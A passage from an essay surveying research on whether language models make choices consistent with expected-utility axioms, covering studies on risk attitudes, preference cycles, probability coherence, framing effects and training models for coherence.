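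Yet Tak and colleagues found near-complete ambiguity aversion when they offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mixture with the same average payoff. This is weaker evidence of the Ellsberg pattern than it sounds, because a model that judged the unknown chance to be 50% would be indifferent and could take the known bet every time without lowering its expected payoff. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred the known urn when it gave them slightly worse odds, and we can't tell from matched bets whether Qwen3-4B would too. The result does suggest that reasoning helps a model most when there is an average to calculate.

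Models may also choose consistently while misjudging their chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a series of programming contracts, with reasoning switched off. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Models also estimated their chance of success on each contract. Their decisions were consistent with maximizing expected utility given those estimates, but the estimates were too high, and newer and larger models were mostly no better at telling which tasks they could do.

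This test was easy to pass because the prizes never changed. Any agent that accepts when success seems likely enough will look like a maximizer, including Buchak's prudent person. The experiment is more informative about why the models lost money. They were overconfident, and no axiom about preferences would correct that.

### Larger models and human preferences

Models that answer without much reasoning have sometimes become more like people as they improved. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested four families of models on questions that psychologists had used on human subjects, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. On a preference question, the human-like answer was the one most people give, which conflicts with expected utility theory.

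| Questions | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like answers, out of 6 on preferences | Claude 2: 1 | Claude 3 Haiku: 3 | Claude 3 Opus: 4 |
| Correct answers, out of 10 on beliefs | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 10 |

One of the preference problems describes the same final sums first as gains and then as losses, much like Yudkowsky's example of the person who imagines being $500 richer. A model that answers as most people do shows a framing effect, which is harder to defend than the usual choices in the Allais paradox.

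Capability may mainly help with problems that have a checkable answer, which would explain the split between the two sets of questions. Questions about preference have no such answer, so a better model of human text may give a more typical human reply. But the models Bini and colleagues tested are old, and none of them reason at length before answering, as some current systems do.

In another comparison, models earned more than people without weighting probabilities more accurately. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 against 360 people on three tasks, with 120 people per task. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of ten red and blue boxes, and players bet on the colour of that box. The models nearly always chose the more common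 colour, which people often failed to do when the split was close to even. All the models but Gemini scored at least as well as people.

But all five models' bets implied more distorted probabilities than people's did. The models gave too much weight to likely events and too little to unlikely ones. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, by contrast, usually gave small probabilities too much weight. A system can therefore beat people at gambling and still depart from expected utility, though in a different way than people do.

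### The case that larger models fit utility functions

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reported the strongest trend towards maximization. They asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They also asked about lotteries over the outcomes. If a model maximizes expected utility, the utility it gives a lottery should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

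Larger models came closer to this and had fewer cycles in their preferences. Of the studies of size and capability, this one comes closest to testing independence, because an agent that gave extra weight to certainty would fail its check.

One objection is that the models only said what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, begin the task they had chosen. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (the correlation with a general index of capability was −0.67).

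Some of this trend arises because weak models often pick an option for its position in the prompt, which can produce cycles whatever the options are. Without the most affected models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for tasks drawn from people's jobs, small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply, correctly, that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it, but learning to ignore an option's position is a much smaller change than acquiring a utility function.

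*Incoherent Values?* makes the more basic objection that it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices, a point Shah had made in a more extreme form. A better test is whether the same values explain new choices when the details change, and on this test the models were less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested. The essay also suggests that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, may make the small model more coherent than the large one. If so, coherence could decrease as capability increases.

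Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models to say, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority of a model's answers fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

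When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings found in the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so their fitted utilities may be more consistent than the models' actual choices.

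Results for investment choices are similarly mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, choose between portfolios by answering with a single word or letter. The models reliably rejected a portfolio with a lower return and more risk than its alternative, and their preferences contained few cycles. But adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two to the other.

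That is a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom. It requires that a preference between two options not change when other options are added or removed, while the axiom requires that it not change when an outcome common to both options is altered. In each of the three pairs of models from the same generation (Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o), the larger model did worse on this measure. The measure may partly penalize decisiveness, since the lowest scorer, Gemma 4, also responded most strongly to differences in value. Even so, the results don't suggest that larger models are more consistent.

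### Newer models

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the basic experiment, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain number of tokens. An agent that cares only about the average payoff switches to the certain option when that option reaches about 10 tokens. For OpenAI's full-sized models, the estimated switching point rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which is as close to the average as a test using whole tokens can show.

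The newer models also gave steadier answers. Dozens of rewordings and irrelevant additions made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which was more cautious and whose switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Opus 5.5 was more cautious still, and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not inevitably make them risk neutral.

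The same experiments show why risk neutrality is a poor measure of capability. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick valued gambles at close to their average payoff, whether that was $10 or $10 million. The stronger models in that test became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid a gamble between $5 million and $15 million. A person with $5 million and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would accept about 8.6% less, since √(10 × 20) − 5 = 9.14. GPT-5.6 Sol's caution is therefore compatible with expected utility, and in a person it would be less odd than valuing the fifteenth million as much as the first.

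Recent models look worse on a test of their beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, for the probabilities of various movements in a share price. They then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the next. It gave the two ranges together a probability of 0.8167, more than the sum of 0.7833. A bettor can buy the two separate bets and sell the combined one. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps the difference in price, about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

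The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent forecaster, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so it was not one of the newest models. However, models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, which gives some support for a link between coherence and capability.

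GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five attempts 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. The losses nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions about a share at once. Stanovich and West's able students were likewise less prone to framing effects when they saw both descriptions. Both the model and the students were able to be consistent, but answering a single question didn't require it.

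Neither study tested the new models on Allais's or Ellsberg's pairs of choices. The latest models tested on the independence axiom itself are those in Tak and colleagues' January 2026 paper, and none of these studies covers the strongest systems available at the end of that year.

### Why the results differ

A model can answer a question about a gamble by producing what a person would probably say, or by calculating the average payoff. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both in 28 models. It used the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss and doubles with each extra toss. The average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play. At the more variable of two settings, 26 of the 28 models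 also named a finite sum, and the median was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average prize $21. At the same setting, 26 of the 28 models based their bids on that average. Limiting the game can only make it worse for the player, so at least a dozen models must have offered more for the worse game. Allais, Savage and Buchak would all call that a mistake. The models probably gave a familiar human answer for the full game but calculated the average for the short one.

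This helps reconcile Bini and colleagues' results with those of Tak and colleagues. A larger model that answers quickly may imitate people better, while a model that reasons is more likely to calculate. Similarly, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that as models grew, they gave the tempting wrong answer to problems like Frederick's bat and ball more often, until the ChatGPT models largely stopped doing so.

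The move towards calculation does not show that models have come to accept the axioms as standards. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier models' choices were closer to expected value when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the arithmetic easier. Models could also depart from expected value very consistently. When a bad outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, some treated the danger as a strict limit, and rewording the problem hardly changed their answers. A model that follows a single clear rule will choose consistently, even if the rule isn't to maximize expected value.

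Training on human approval is another possible cause. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human raters reward answers that reflect human preferences, which would make newer models more human-like on questions of taste. Huang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, a related kind of training. The trained versions often bid less and gave fewer bizarre answers, but most of their other response patterns did not change. So this training may make a model sound prudent without giving it a stable attitude to risk.

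Prompts can also change the results. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, their answers became somewhat more rational. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it never gambled. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning. An experiment with one fixed prompt may therefore measure the character that the prompt suggests as much as the model itself.

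The difficulty of the task also matters. Reasoning helps models choose between simple gambles, but Hägele and colleagues found that models became more erratic the longer they reasoned or acted. Both findings can be true, because comparing two gambles takes a few lines of arithmetic, while a long task offers many chances to go wrong. A system could satisfy independence whenever it chooses between two lotteries and still pursue a month-long project incoherently.

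The tests also use different standards of rationality. Someone who follows Buchak's rule would pass many of them, because she ranks gambles consistently and has ordinary probabilities, even though she may choose A and D.

| Test | What a model must do | Would she pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues | Satisfy four axioms, including independence | No |
| Mazeika and colleagues, on lotteries | Value a lottery at its average utility | No |
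| Wang and colleagues | Avoid preference cycles | Yes |
| Barkan and colleagues | Accept contracts when success is likely enough | Yes |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Give probabilities that fit together | Yes |
| Buchanan and Foster | Avoid cycles and inferior portfolios, and ignore irrelevant ones | Yes |

Most of the recent evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from tests that someone who makes the typical Allais choices would pass. It suggests that capable models will have fewer preference cycles and less contradictory beliefs, but it is little help in predicting whether they will stop giving extra weight to certainty.

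### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Developers could also deliberately train a model to be coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes generating artificial choice problems, checking a model's answers against each other, and penalizing contradictions during training. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether some set of probabilities or utilities could explain all the model's answers.

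He describes three penalties. The penalty for beliefs is the profit that a bettor could guarantee, the same quantity he later measured with Sarkar. The penalty for choices from budgets is how far the consistency score used by Choi and colleagues falls below 1. The third penalty covers investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, and it is zero only if one set of probabilities and one risk-averse utility function explain all the choices. Training on it would directly discourage the Ellsberg pattern.

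A model needs little capability to score high on the second measure. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, averaged more than 0.997 and scored higher than people in comparable experiments. He warns that those tests used only two goods and few budgets, and that richer problems might reveal more contradictions.

Developers would also have to choose which axioms to enforce. Andrews notes that some people might want a system that faces real uncertainty to be ambiguity-averse, and that a developer could use tests based on Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule instead of Savage's. Training can also set a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly risk-neutral and another to be more cautious, and both closely matched their targets. A model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

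Coherence that a developer deliberately builds into a model is no evidence for Omohundro's prediction. Better evidence would come from a model that becomes more coherent when its training rewards something else. Andrews reports one such case, in which Nikhil Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly. Its forecasts also became less vulnerable to bets that guarantee a loss, although the training didn't reward this. Yudkowsky expected this kind of side effect, but the result concerns beliefs, where incoherence directly makes predictions worse. No similar result exists for the Allais pattern, and rewarding a model for results might not reduce that pattern if the model can avoid losses by keeping to its plans.

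If developers adopt penalties like these, tests of the axioms will become harder to interpret. A model that never chooses both A and D may avoid that pattern because its training penalized it. To find out whether capability alone has the same effect, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger models, and know enough about their training to be sure that none were trained for consistency.
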